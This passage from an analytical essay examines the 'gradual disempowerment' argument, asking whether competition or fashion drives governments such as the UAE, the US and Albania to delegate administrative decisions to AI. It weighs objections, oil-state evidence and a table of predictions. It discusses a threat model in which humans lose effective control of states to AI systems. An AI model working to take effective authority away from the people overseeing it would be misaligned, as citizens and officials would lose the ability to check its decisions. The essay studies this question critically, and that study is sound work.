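Al Olama also said the government chose its 50 percent target because of this mapping. That is hard to reconcile with the timing of the survey, unless there was an earlier, rougher one. The government hasn't said which services are in the excluded 30 percent. Al Olama described the risk as too high "currently", so the list could shrink as the deadline approaches.

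Nobody knows how much delegation citizens would choose. The National cites a 2025 survey by the consulting firm KPMG in which people in the UAE were much more optimistic about AI than the global average. But someone can be optimistic about AI and still want a person to decide their visa application. American voters elected a president who promised to cut government, but they didn't vote on whether ChatGPT should help choose the cuts.

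Premise 4 is about a more distant future. Kulveit and colleagues think states serve people partly because states depend on them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. The US government still gets most of its revenue from taxes on personal income and wages, so losing a tenth of its civilian staff barely changes that dependence. The UAE is also a poor test, because it has no personal income tax and has long relied on oil, so its government depended little on taxing its citizens' work even before AI arrived.

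Oil states are still a useful comparison, because their governments can fund themselves without most people's labor. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no such effect. Researchers still disagree about oil's political effects after a century of oil production, so a confident prediction about AI seems premature.

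### How strong the pressure is

A firm that falls behind its competitors may close, but governments rarely collapse. A ministry that is slow to issue permits will still be there in ten years, so competition removes bad administration much less effectively than it removes bad firms. Those who argue that competition pushes governments to delegate can reply that leaders may lose office, investment or prestige long before the state disappears, and that wars do destroy governments. The point about wars is convincing for weapons and intelligence, but none of the three governments' AI drives was mainly military.

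*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a few powerful leaders who deal with each other repeatedly could agree not to race. That may be realistic for the few countries that build the most advanced AI, but it is less realistic for permits and tenders, because close to 200 governments handle them and none can easily see whether officials elsewhere still read the files. The paper also questions whether delegation is bad in itself, since AI that reliably served people's interests might govern better than people do, in which case citizens would be mistaken to choose less delegation.

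Their author thinks the people who hold formal power over the state would keep it, so the real danger is power concentrating in a small group. This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose control, but it moves rather quickly from formal to effective authority. A minister can keep every legal power and still approve whatever the software proposes, as Aghion and Tirole's overloaded boss does. The author answers that truthful AI advisers would warn leaders, but this assumes that the hardest part of the problem, making those advisers truthful, has been solved.

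Courts and voters can also punish mistakes. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that slows it, such as conflict and organized opposition. These accounts describe a society that slides toward disaster while hardly anyone resists. Events in the United States support his argument. Historians sued over the humanities grants and won, and reporters and members of Congress forced the veterans' department to defend its cancellations.

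That protection is slow and uneven. The humanities ruling came 13 months after the letters, and residents of the UAE are much less likely to get help from courts or the press. Some damage is also hard to undo by the time people object. The Government Accountability Office warned in March 2026 that cuts at the IRS had left it with fewer people who could develop and support AI tools. Finding the errors would take people with those skills. Jedlička himself lists this kind of lock-in among the forces that shape how technology spreads.

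Many announced projects also stall. SweetREX has led to no known repeals, and Diella has awarded no contracts. Defenders of the argument could answer that the announced projects are the wrong ones to watch. US agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in the inventory published in April 2026, more than double the total a year earlier. Most of these got no press conference, and officials can stop reading AI-written drafts without announcing it. But nobody has measured how many of these uses settle a decision.

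### Telling competition from fashion

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organizations facing uncertainty tend to copy others that look successful, whether or not the copied practice works. A wave of AI ministers could spread that way without any government gaining an advantage. The two explanations predict different things:

| What to look at | If competition for results drives adoption | If fashion drives it |
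|---|---|---|
| Which services change first | Those that firms compare between countries, such as customs and licences | Those that photograph well, such as avatars and board seats |
| What triggers a new project | A rival's services become measurably faster | A rival gets headlines |
| What happens after a project fails abroad | Other governments drop or redesign theirs | Others go ahead until attention moves on |
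| Whether officials still check decisions | Checks disappear where they cost business, even if errors rise | Checks mostly stay, because the title is enough |
| What the government publishes | Times and error rates, at least to firms it wants to attract | The number of agents and the date of the launch |

So far, most of the evidence from Albania and Kazakhstan is in the right-hand column. The UAE has some evidence in both columns, since traders compare services like food imports.

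Fashion can turn into real pressure. Jedlička cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will. If enough finance ministers believe that investors judge a country by its AI agents, investors may start to ask about them, and a government without agents will have a problem that didn't exist before.

The Gulf may provide a fairly clear test by 2028. If import approvals in Abu Dhabi really take minutes, shipping records should show whether traders move cargo there from neighboring ports. If traders do move, and the neighbors respond by dropping their own officials' checks even though mistakes increase, that would be good evidence for premises 2 and 3. If the neighbors appoint AI ministers when cargo hasn't moved, they are more likely to be following a fashion than responding to competition.
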